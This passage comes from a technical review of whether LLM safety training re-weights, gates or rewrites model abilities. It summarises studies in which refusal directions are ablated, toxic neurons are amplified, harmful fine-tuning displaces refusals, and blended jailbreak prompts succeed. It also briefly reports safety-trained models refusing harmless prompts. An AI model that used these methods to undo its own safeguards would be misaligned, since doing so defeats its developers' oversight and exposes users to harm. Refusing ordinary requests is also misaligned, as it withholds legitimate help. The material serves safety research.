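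If the reward also varies among compliant answers, the odds of refusing follow a more general rule:

new odds = old odds × (average of exp(r/β) over refusals) / (average of exp(r/β) over compliant answers)

Both averages use the starting model's probabilities. In the next table, the starting model answers the harmful request in detail 57% of the time and vaguely 38% of the time. In the last column, vague answers get a reward of 0.2, perhaps because human raters found them less alarming.

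| Response to the harmful request | Before training | Reward of 0.5 for refusing | Same, plus 0.2 for vague answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 5% | 89% | 69% |
| Detailed answer | 57% | 7% | 5% |
| Vague answer | 38% | 5% | 26% |
| Detailed answers as a share of compliance | 60% | 60% | 17% |

The small reward for vagueness makes refusals rise less, because some of the probability they would have gained goes to vague compliance instead. It also changes what the model says when it complies. This change counts as rewriting as defined earlier, even though training has only multiplied each answer's probability by a number.

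Any trained model can be described as a re-weighting of the original. Whatever probabilities π(y) the trained model assigns, it is the exact optimum for the reward r(y) = β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], where π₀ is the original model. The claim that safety training re-weights existing answers therefore cannot be tested until its supporters specify which answers share a weight. The testable version is that all compliant answers to a request share one weight.

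That version is hard to satisfy when the penalty is weak. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by more than 10⁴³, and a difference of 0.001 multiplies it by 2.7. A reward model would have to score all compliant answers almost identically to leave their relative probabilities unchanged, which is unlikely when it learns its scores from people's comparisons of whole answers.

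### How the penalty protects compliant answers

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove an identity that separates the two kinds of change. They consider outputs that fall into two classes with no overlap. If s₀ is the old probability of refusing and s the new one, the identity reads

KL(new ‖ old) = s ln(s/s₀) + (1 − s) ln[(1 − s)/(1 − s₀)] + s × KL(refusals) + (1 − s) × KL(compliant answers)

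The first two terms measure the change in the probability of refusing. The other two measure changes in the relative probabilities of different refusals and of different compliant answers. If the reward depends only on whether the model refuses, changing the relative probabilities of compliant answers increases the penalty without increasing the reward, so the optimal solution keeps them the same.

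However, the last term is weighted by 1 − s, the trained model's own probability of complying. The more often the model refuses, the less the penalty protects the answers it would otherwise give, so it provides very little protection for the dangerous requests that safety training targets. In the example with 89% refusals, replacing every detailed answer with a vague one would add a penalty of only about 0.01 units of reward. With 99.9% refusals, the penalty would be about 0.0001. A slight error in the reward model, or a side effect of training on other requests, could easily outweigh that.

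Supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty in its basic form, but Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyse it similarly. They distinguish a model that stops using an old behaviour from one whose version of the behaviour drifts. In their simplified setting, training on new behaviour alone drives the weight of the old behaviour to zero, even if the model represents the old behaviour perfectly. If a share λ of the training data shows the old behaviour, the model retains it with weight λ. By this analysis, a model trained only on refusing a kind of request could stop complying without losing the ability to comply. The result assumes either that the old and new behaviours have separate parameters or that they are far apart in a model with two bell-shaped distributions. A language model uses the same parameters for refusals and answers, so training on one can disturb the other.

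### How closely real training reaches the optimum

The formula describes the target of training, which a real training run only approximates. Korbak and colleagues point out that the network may be unable to produce the target distribution with any setting of its weights. They also acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in published experiments, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model.

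*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes PPO, a widely used training algorithm, as one way to approximately optimise the penalised objective. PPO repeatedly samples answers, scores them and updates the weights. The reference model has usually already had supervised fine-tuning, so even the exact optimum would re-weight the fine-tuned model's answers rather than the base model's.

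Because a model learns directly only from the answers it samples during training, answers it rarely gives can become rarer even when the objective doesn't require it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that a basic training method called REINFORCE can cause "coverage collapse", in which the model loses probability on good answers that the base model would have given. The analysis allows for a penalty on divergence from the base model, so such a penalty doesn't guarantee that training preserves what the base model could do.

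*ARMOR* (2026) reports a related problem in experiments. The researchers took a model at its best point, just before further training made it worse, and resumed training with penalties of different strengths. No penalty strength kept training stable while still improving the model. They attribute this to the usual penalty, which is large when a model gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but small when it stops giving some of the answers the reference model would give. A model can therefore collapse onto a few kinds of answer with little penalty.

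These findings weaken the inference from the formula to actual models. A measured change in compliant answers could come from the reward, the approximation or both, and the size of the penalty alone is not enough to tell which. The findings do not show that safety training destroys anything, since a rare answer may still be recoverable.

### Alignment as a smaller weight on bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reach a similar picture without assuming any particular training method. They describe the model as a mixture of two components, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

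P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Each component is a full probability distribution over text, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved one before the model has read any prompt. In its simplest form, alignment lowers α. The framework, called behavior expectation bounds, scores every sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good behaviour). A model's alignment is the average score of the sentences it produces.

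A prompt updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by the ratio of the prompt's probability under that component to its probability under the other. The weight α is therefore an ordinary prior, which enough evidence in the prompt can overcome.

Their main theorem concerns how much evidence that takes. Let γ be a negative number that bounds the average score of the ill-behaved component, and let D measure how different the two components are. For any small ε, some prompt exists after which the model's average score is below γ + ε, and its length in sentences need be no more than

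[ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / D

The theorem relies on four assumptions:

- The probabilities of whole texts follow the mixture, with α greater than zero.
- The ill-behaved component scores no higher than γ on average, whatever the prompt.
- The components remain distinguishable, so that the average divergence between their predictions for the next sentence stays above D however long the text becomes.
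- A true behaviour score exists for each sentence.

The first assumption is easy to satisfy, since any distribution can be written as a mixture. The bound depends mostly on the third, because if the two components made increasingly similar predictions as a text went on, the evidence would stop accumulating and the bound would not hold.

A very small α gives limited protection because the bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and D between 5 and 20. With values of 18 and 5, and ε = 0.1, the bound is just over four sentences. Making α a million times smaller would add fewer than three sentences. The theorem gives no guarantee when α is exactly zero, so it would not cover a method that removed the behaviour.

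Nobody can extract the true components from a model, so the experiments used substitutes. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-13B-chat to show an undesirable behaviour and treated it as the ill-behaved component. As the theory predicts, the original model's outputs approached the substitute's within a few sentences. The behaviours they studied, low agreeableness and hostility to immigration, involve attitude more than technical knowledge, so the results don't show that a model would give a competent answer to a dangerous scientific question.

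One of their measurements also fits poorly with pure re-weighting. If training changed only α, the components would stay the same and so would D, but the estimate of D was about five times larger for the chat model than for the pretrained one. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that human-feedback training makes bad behaviour less likely but more distinct, which could make it easier to trigger. The substitutes make the measurement tentative, but if it is right, such training alters the components as well as their weights.

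### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Another argument for re-weighting is that it takes little training to turn a base model into an assistant. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which states that a model learns nearly everything it knows and can do in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use in conversation. The word "subdistribution" suggests that alignment selects from what the model could already produce.

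"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested the hypothesis by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. In a closer check of 50 answers, 88% met the requirements of the prompt.

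Only 13 of the training examples involved toxic or malicious requests, and the answers partly or fully declined them. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, and to 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when the malicious intent was implicit. Thirteen examples are too few to teach much about danger, so most of what the model needed in order to refuse must have come from pretraining. But Zhou and colleagues report these figures only for the fine-tuned model, so we cannot tell from them how cautious the base model already was.

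Results from prompting also support this view. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports that well-chosen instructions and examples in the prompt close much of the gap between base and tuned models without changing the weights.

The hypothesis has drawn several objections. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, an online essay, calls its wording vague and disputes its most concrete implication, that a small set of examples is enough to tune a model well. It also finds the evidence in *LIMA* thin, partly because Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert found that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training than the hypothesis seems to allow. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that retraining only a model's output layer was not enough for good performance on reasoning tasks, and concluded that learning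 these tasks goes beyond the superficial.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) respond by making the hypothesis measurable. They define a task's complexity at a given level of performance as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level. The conditional complexity is the length of the shortest such program when it can use a model's weights. The hypothesis is then that, for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough if it has access to a pretrained model.

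Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that contained a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of additional weights. They tested three open models on school mathematics, English-to-French translation and instruction following, none of which involved refusal.

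| Model and task | Program length | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B, mathematics | About 0.5 kilobytes | 72.2% correct |
| Olmo3-32B, mathematics | About 151 kilobytes | 78.4% correct |
| Olmo3-7B, translation | About 0.5 kilobytes | BLEU score of 34.4, up from 22.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B, mathematics | About 6.2 gigabytes | Highest level reached by the pretrained model |

So a program the size of a single image can be enough to adapt a model to some tasks, but reaching a pretrained model's best performance can take a far larger program, as the last row shows. After the developers' post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte made little further difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach. However, the post-training data included training examples for the mathematics and instruction tasks, which may explain part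 of the effect.

This framework answers some of the critics' objections. A task may require little information to perform well but a great deal to saturate, so both observations can be true. Retraining the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so its failure on reasoning tasks does not show that the model lacked the knowledge.

A short program can do more than change a prior. A one-line instruction to answer only in French changes nearly every probability in the within-compliance distribution. Low complexity is evidence that a model already has the ability a task needs, but it does not distinguish a constant offset from a request-dependent one, or either of them from rewriting. Researchers could study safety training directly by measuring the length of the shortest program that restores a harmful ability to a model that refuses. If training had only changed the odds of refusing,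 a very short program should be enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to the release of model weights, but they did not test it on an unsafe task.

### Refusals in base models

If safety training only re-weights answers, models should already produce some refusals before it begins. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models on a set of harmful requests. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 35% and Mistral-7B refused 16%.

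These refusals appear to have identifiable causes inside the networks. Yu and colleagues searched each model for a small set of neurons that would produce refusals on its own and whose removal would make the model comply. They found sets that made up less than 1% of the network. On a separate benchmark, disabling Llama's set raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 48% to 91%. Disabling random sets of the same size had a much smaller effect. A large effect was to be expected, because the search explicitly favoured neurons whose removal led to compliance, but the effect also appeared on requests outside the search data.

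A base model may already have had a form of safety training, however, because web text now includes many transcripts of chatbots refusing requests, and some developers add refusals to the pretraining data on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a data set of dialogues, made from harmful web pages, in which one speaker declines a request and explains why. If a model pretrained on such text refuses requests, this shows that later training has something to amplify, but not that a model would learn to refuse from ordinary human writing.

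The refusal rates that Yu and colleagues measured also indicate how large an offset re-weighting would need. If every harmful request had the average refusal probability, an offset of 4.7 would take Llama from 48% to 99%, and an offset of 6.3 would take Mistral to 99%. With β = 0.1, these offsets correspond to reward differences of about 0.5 and 0.6. The true offsets would have to be larger, because refusal probability varies between requests and using the average understates the offset needed.

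## The view that safety training adds a detector and a switch

If the offset varies between requests, something in the network has to set its size. On this view, safety training leaves the model's abilities in place and adds two things: a detector that recognises certain inputs and a switch that routes them to a refusal. If s(x) is the detector's score for request x, and k is the strength of the switch, the view predicts that

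new log-odds of refusal = old log-odds of refusal + k × s(x)

If every request had the same score, this would be a constant offset, as with a changed prior. A useful detector instead gives harmless requests a score near zero. In the invented example below, k is 10.

| Request | Score | Added log-odds | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1% | 1.6% |
| Harmful | 0.70 | 7.0 | 10% | 99% |
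| Harmful but disguised | 0.08 | 0.8 | 10% | 20% |

This view also predicts, as the last row shows, that when the detector misses a harmful request, the model will answer it as well as it did before safety training, because the switch leaves the underlying ability intact.

### Wrappers and revival in toy models

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, needed a definition of capability that did not depend on what a model outputs. They split each input x into an identifier, which specifies the task, and the data x_d on which to perform it. A model M has a capability C, on a given range of inputs, if for every input in that range some layer l satisfies

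Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)

Here f_C gives the correct result, and Read_l is a linear readout of layer l. The range matters because a circuit that adds 8-bit numbers can't add larger ones.

The experiments used small transformers with known tasks because it is hard to know what a large language model can do or what its training data contained. For some, a tool called Tracr compiled a program directly into the weights. Others were trained on strings generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds strings through random choices. In the main experiment, pretraining taught a model to count letters in a string. In some versions, the letter it had to count was almost always a. Fine-tuning then taught it to count b. In much of the fine-tuning data, the count of b was exactly one more than the count of a, so the model could count a as before and add one.

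Models that had rarely counted b in pretraining took this shortcut, and their accuracy at counting the letter a collapsed. But after fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the skill and made the model worse at the new task. A linear probe could usually still read the count of a from the intermediate layers. Jain and colleagues call the small transformation that fine-tuning adds to an existing capability a "wrapper". Similarly, the compiled models usually kept attending to the old letter after fine-tuning at a low rate.

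The researchers also retrained the models on the original task, counting a. Models that had more practice counting b in pretraining regained their accuracy within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had relied on the shortcut needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had never learned to count a needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The models with more practice therefore relearned the task much faster than a model learning it from scratch, but those that had relied on the shortcut were only modestly faster.

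Jain and colleagues ran a more realistic test on small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models in several ways to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, as judged by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
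| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Same, with randomisation added | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The last two models were at first equally unlikely to write a twist, but the one that had previously been able to recovered faster than the control learned. This is better evidence of a surviving ability than recovery alone, because the control shows how quickly a model learns to write twists from scratch. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so an experiment without the early measurements would have missed the difference. The samples may have been small, since nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth.

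These experiments support only half of the detector-and-switch view. They show that the models' abilities survived beneath a small added transformation, but none of the models had learned to refuse, and a rule such as "add one" does not separate dangerous inputs from safe ones.

### How the weight change singles out unsafe requests

The other half comes from Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They start from the observation that whether a request is unsafe depends on the combination of a task and its object. Designing a bicycle is harmless, and so is recounting the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not. They built an artificial language with the same property, in which symbols for tasks combine with strings from a grammar. They trained small transformers to carry out the tasks, and then to output a "null" symbol for unsafe combinations.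 For the last stage, they compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of unlearning.

Their analysis focuses on the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which is the part of each transformer block that processes every token position separately. Let a be the input to its first layer, W the layer's weights before safety training, and ΔW the change that safety training makes. The layer then computes

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

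A singular value decomposition breaks the added term into simple parts:

ΔWa = Σ_i σ_i (v_i · a) u_i

Each part measures how far the input points along a direction v_i, multiplies the result by a strength σ_i, and writes it along another direction u_i. So v_i can act as a detector, with u_i carrying its output.

In the toy models, unsafe inputs aligned with the leading v_i much more than safe inputs did, and ΔW had almost no effect on safe inputs. The directions u_i lay mostly in the null space of W transposed, which the original layer cannot write to. Safety training therefore added a component to the activations of unsafe inputs that the original layer could not have produced, and these activations formed a separate cluster from those of safe inputs. If later layers raise the odds of refusal in proportion to this component, safety training adds an offset that depends on the request, with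 v_i · a as the score.

Jain and colleagues also multiplied the weight change ΔW by different factors. Raising the factor from 0 to 1 increased the separation between the clusters. With factors above 1, the supervised fine-tuned model resisted jailbreaks better and still performed well on safe inputs. This is stronger evidence than the geometry alone because it shows how increasing the weight change affects behaviour.

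The attack results mostly fit the view's predictions. Against a DPO-trained model, prompts that combined a safe task with an unsafe one succeeded 31.5% of the time, and prompts whose text blended safe and unsafe subject matter succeeded 97.2% of the time. The successful attacks produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, and ΔW hardly affected them. But the analysis covered only successful attacks, and inputs that a model doesn't refuse are likely to resemble safe ones internally whatever the mechanism.

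The toy set-up also made a clean result more likely, because every unsafe input had the same correct output, which tends to make a network map them all to one place. After training, a single direction accounted for nearly 62% of the unsafe cluster's summed singular values, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B when they compared the pretrained models with their chat versions on 500 safe and unsafe instructions. However, the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions and hold conversations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training.

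### Toxic language in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied ordinary English in GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters. They relied on a way of writing the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ_i g(k_i · x) v_i

Here x is the internal state, and g is a function that is large for large inputs and close to zero for negative inputs. The key vector k_i determines when neuron i fires, and the value vector v_i is what the neuron then adds to the state.

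To find the neurons that promote toxic language, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 560,000 internet comments labelled as toxic or not. They selected the 128 value vectors that were closest in direction to the probe, many of which raised the probability of swear words and insults. They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

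The weights hardly changed, and every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version (1 means the same direction). The toxic value vectors were still there, but they were activated less because tiny changes in many earlier neurons together shifted the incoming state away from the regions that trigger them. Much of this shift came from inactive neurons. Their activations are slightly negative rather than zero, so a change in their value vectors pushes the state in the direction opposite to that change.

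Lee and colleagues then multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which widened the regions where those neurons respond. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and the model did not get worse at predicting text. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the capability instead of removing it.

The shift in the internal state, called an "offset", has different effects on different prompts. A similar shift can have a large effect on a prompt that was about to trigger a toxic neuron and none on a prompt that was not, so the offset is not a fixed addition to the log-odds of refusing. The model also did not refuse anything, but used a milder word where it had previously completed a sentence with an obscenity. This is a change in the within-compliance distribution, so it counts as rewriting, with the old continuations still recoverable.

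Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute the role of the toxic neurons. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations and measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced. They used a different toxicity scorer, so their GPT-2 figures differ from those of Lee and colleagues.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the fall due to the toxic neurons |
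|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

The rest of the effect came from small changes throughout the network. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, for a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues copied the post-DPO activations into only the neurons whose contribution had fallen, toxicity fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as far in Llama and Gemma. In Llama, they also reduced toxicity as much as DPO did, without any training, by changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, though the text then matched real Wikipedia continuations slightly less well.

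Yang and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, think that the harmful capability survives DPO, and describe it as "thinly masked". Amplifying seven toxic neurons can bring toxicity back even if DPO worked mostly through other neurons, so the experiment by Lee and colleagues does not show how DPO reduced toxicity, and the two studies are compatible. The results of Yang and colleagues count against a switch with a definite location, but they depend on one probe direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions for toxicity in GPT-2, many neurons were toxic along one and anti-toxic along another.

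### One refusal direction or several

Researchers have also studied refusal directly, rather than using toxicity as a stand-in. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the models' internal representations. Removing this direction suppresses refusals, and adding it causes them.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) complicates this account. It reports cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal, and it found them in all the models it tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

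In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that assume the model has a body. On Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6, but adding almost any of them had much the same effect. Adding the hate-speech direction, for example, made Gemma refuse 100% of both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording, such as whether the model cited safety or said it did not understand.

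The directions differed more when they were removed. Removing the general safety direction turned 2% to 14% of refusals into non-refusals on a mixed set of prompts, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds together turned 70% to 87%. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with additional features for particular topics and styles.

The steering result also shows that the switch is separate from the detector. Adding a fixed vector to every request acts much like a large constant offset, and the model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. An ordinary chat model can, so its selectivity must come from whatever determines how strongly each request activates the direction.

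Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Shifts*, took harmless requests that Llama-2-7B-chat wrongly refused and subtracted increasing multiples of the refusal direction until the model answered. Requests that pointed further along the direction needed larger corrections (correlation 0.63). This pattern is consistent with an offset that depends on the request, but a constant offset would also produce it. If training pushed every request equally far towards refusal, those that started closer to the threshold would end up further past it and need a larger correction. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a comparison with the model before safety training.

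### What the detector responds to

Several findings suggest that detecting harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) cites Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models represent harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal later.

The information needed for detection also exists before safety training. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) applied linear probes to five Mamba base models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. Mamba models process text through a running state instead of a transformer's attention mechanism. The probes scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 89% to 99% of the time. Safety training may therefore only need to connect a model's existing knowledge of harm to refusals.

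*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traces this process in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout training. The model's representation of moral content had mostly formed by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later training left it there. Reblitz-Richardson computed the refusal direction by contrasting requests that the chat model refuses with requests that it answers, then used the same contrast to compute a direction in the base model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.155. That is about twice the 95th percentile for matched random directions, so the base model had at most a weak precursor, and later training seems to have built the refusal direction largely from scratch.

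To find out what refusals depended on, Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of OLMo-3's moral representation from one request into a closely matched one. Copying more of the representation kept changing the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single direction for harm could produce. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero and hardly affected the moral judgements. OLMo-3 therefore appears to base its refusals on a narrow harm signal, although it represents much more about right and wrong. This causal test covered 42 pairs of requests in one model, and in Llama-3.1-8B refusal drew on broader moral content.

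The finding that safety training builds a new refusal direction seems to conflict with evidence that base models already refuse some requests. Joad and colleagues cite research by Kissane and colleagues (2024) in which refusal directions from chat models also worked in base models, which suggests that training amplifies an existing mechanism. Both findings could hold if a base model can refuse by more than one route and training adds a stronger one. Amplifying an existing route could amount to little more than a change in the odds, which would fit the re-weighting view, whereas a new route could respond to features of a request that had no influence on refusals before.

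Models also refuse when they don't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these refusals with safety refusals, using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asked about something unknowable or fictional, another asked for something unsafe, and the other two were answerable versions. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had peak cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy.

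Son and colleagues suggest that the network first settles on refusal, then specifies the reason in later layers. If so, activity along the shared direction does not show whether a model is withholding an answer or lacks one. The pattern may look cleaner than usual because the researchers kept only sets of prompts on which all six models refused and answered as intended.

### Where refusal sits in the network

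Lee and colleagues noticed that the changes in GPT-2 were spread across many layers, whereas the wrappers in the toy models were in the later ones. They suggest that the difference may be due to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which discourages large local changes.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied parts of a safety-trained model, RealSafe-R1-7B, into the model it was trained from, to find which weights produce the refusals. They tested the hybrids on 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the original answered. Copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, and copying all the attention weights, which move information between token positions, produced 8. At least 31 of the 100 refusals therefore needed more than either set of weights alone.

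Zong and colleagues also divided the MLP layers into blocks of four. Layers 8 to 11 had the largest effect, which fits the depth at which Son and colleagues found the two refusal directions most alike. But this block produced only 13 refusals by itself, and layers 20 to 23 produced 11. In searches for the best combination, layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six pairings of model and test set, though in two pairings they tied with other blocks on refusals and won on a secondary criterion. The evidence is therefore too weak to call the effect "concentrated". The blocks also interacted, since copying six of the seven produced 64 refusals and adding the last one reduced this to 61.

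Transplanting the MLP weights also transferred a fault of the safety training, the refusal of harmless prompts. The hybrid with all the MLP weights refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid. If the detector and its errors are in the same weights, copying or deleting whole components cannot separate them.

### From surviving information to surviving ability

The argument that abilities survive safety training relies heavily on linear probes, which are much better at showing that a model can count than that it can do dangerous tasks. A count is a single number, so if a probe can read it from a layer, the model has little left to compute. Instructions for making a weapon run to hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before, and no single layer contains the whole answer. Even in the story experiment, the probe tested whether a model could represent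 the presence of a twist, which is easier than writing one. The retraining test is more informative because it measures what the model produces.

A probe can also find information that the model does not use. In OLMo-3, a probe could identify moral content with 100% accuracy at every stage of training, yet refusals depended on little of that information. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* describes the same difficulty for prompts in coded form. When a model fails to refuse such a prompt, it may not have recognised the harm, or it may have recognised it and failed to act on it. The first problem calls for better safety data and the second for a better connection to the refusal mechanism, but refusal rates cannot distinguish them. The researchers tried to do so with a probe but withdrew the attempt because they had tested the probe only by correlation, not by intervening on the model.

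Fast recovery is similarly ambiguous. In the toy models, retraining seemed to remove a thin layer over an unchanged capability. But *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples displaced the refusal directions themselves, so retraining may change the switch as well as expose the capability behind it.

The evidence is also limited because it comes mostly from small models. GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards, and most of the work on refusal directions used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion or more, where redundant circuits might separate directions that act together in smaller models. Toxic language is also a weak test of whether a capability survives safety training, since a single swear word can raise the toxicity score, while a useful technical answer needs many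 correct steps.

Small changes in the weights don't show that a capability remains. In GPT-2, changes that kept every cosine similarity between the original and tuned weights above 0.99 halved the toxicity score, and changes just as small could in principle disrupt a long chain of technical reasoning. Determining whether a model can still carry out a dangerous task requires testing it on that task.

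## The view that safety training rewrites the model or removes abilities

Lin argues that fine-tuning produces a different policy, meaning a different rule for choosing what to write, because it changes the weights that hold the model's knowledge. On this view, safety training cannot be a switch added to an unchanged model. The model was not neutral before fine-tuning either, since its pretraining text already reflected the norms, omissions and biases of its sources. Lin recommends comparing the model with and without fine-tuning while holding any external filters fixed, and recording every difference, not just refusals.

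Lin's main example is DeepSeek-R1. When a prompt combines a politically sensitive question with other questions, the model may stop its step-by-step reasoning once the sensitive part appears. A switch between answering and refusing would not obviously interrupt the reasoning. But Lin reports that independent groups retrained or edited the released weights so that the model answered political questions and kept most of its reasoning ability. Lin therefore describes the censorship as a "substantial but partly editable component of the learned policy".

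People who reject the detachable-layer picture often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- **Representations have changed.** The network encodes requests, harm or refusal differently than before. Comparing internal states before and after training can show this.
- **Safety is entangled with useful features.** Changing how safely the model behaves also changes how useful it is. The evidence for this comes from interventions that aim at one and affect both.
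- **An ability is gone.** This is removal, and only tests of the ability itself can show it.

None of the claims on this list implies the next. For example, a network could rotate all its representations and still produce the same text, and two abilities that share every feature could both survive training.

### A local model of a behaviour

Wang and colleagues provide the most explicit account of what it would mean for training to rewrite a model's internal states. They approximate the log-odds that a model shows some behaviour on input x as

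log-odds ≈ β · z(x) + τ, where z(x) = Uᵀφ(x)

Here φ(x) is the internal state that input x produces. The chart U is a small set of directions along which the states linked to the behaviour vary, and z(x) is x's position in the chart. Occupancy is where inputs fall in the chart. The gain β measures how strongly movement within the chart affects the behaviour. The threshold τ is the same for every input, and a higher τ makes the behaviour more likely.

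The same formula follows from Bayes' rule if the positions of inputs with and without the behaviour form two bell-shaped clusters with the same spread. In that case

β = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

τ = ln(π₁/π₀) − ½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the centres of the clusters, Σ is their shared covariance, and π₁ and π₀ are the priors. The priors appear only in the first term of τ. If training did nothing except raise the prior for refusal from 5% to 50%, τ would rise by 2.94, while the chart, the gain and the position of each request would stay the same. The converse does not hold, because the second term of τ depends on the cluster centres, so the threshold can move even when the prior has not.

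The table applies the formula to refusal, using invented numbers and a one-dimensional chart. The harmless request starts at position −2 and the harmful one at 1.

| What training changes | Refuses harmless request | Refuses harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gain 2, threshold −1) | 0.7% | 73% |
| Threshold rises to 1 | 4.7% | 95% |
| Gain rises to 3 | 0.1% | 88% |
| Harmful request moves to position 2 | 0.7% | 95% |

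Only the change of threshold is a constant offset. The offsets from the other two changes vary by request. Wang and colleagues call all three changes "reweighting", so their category is much broader than a change of prior. They use "rewriting" only for cases where the chart moves.

### How far training moved the charts

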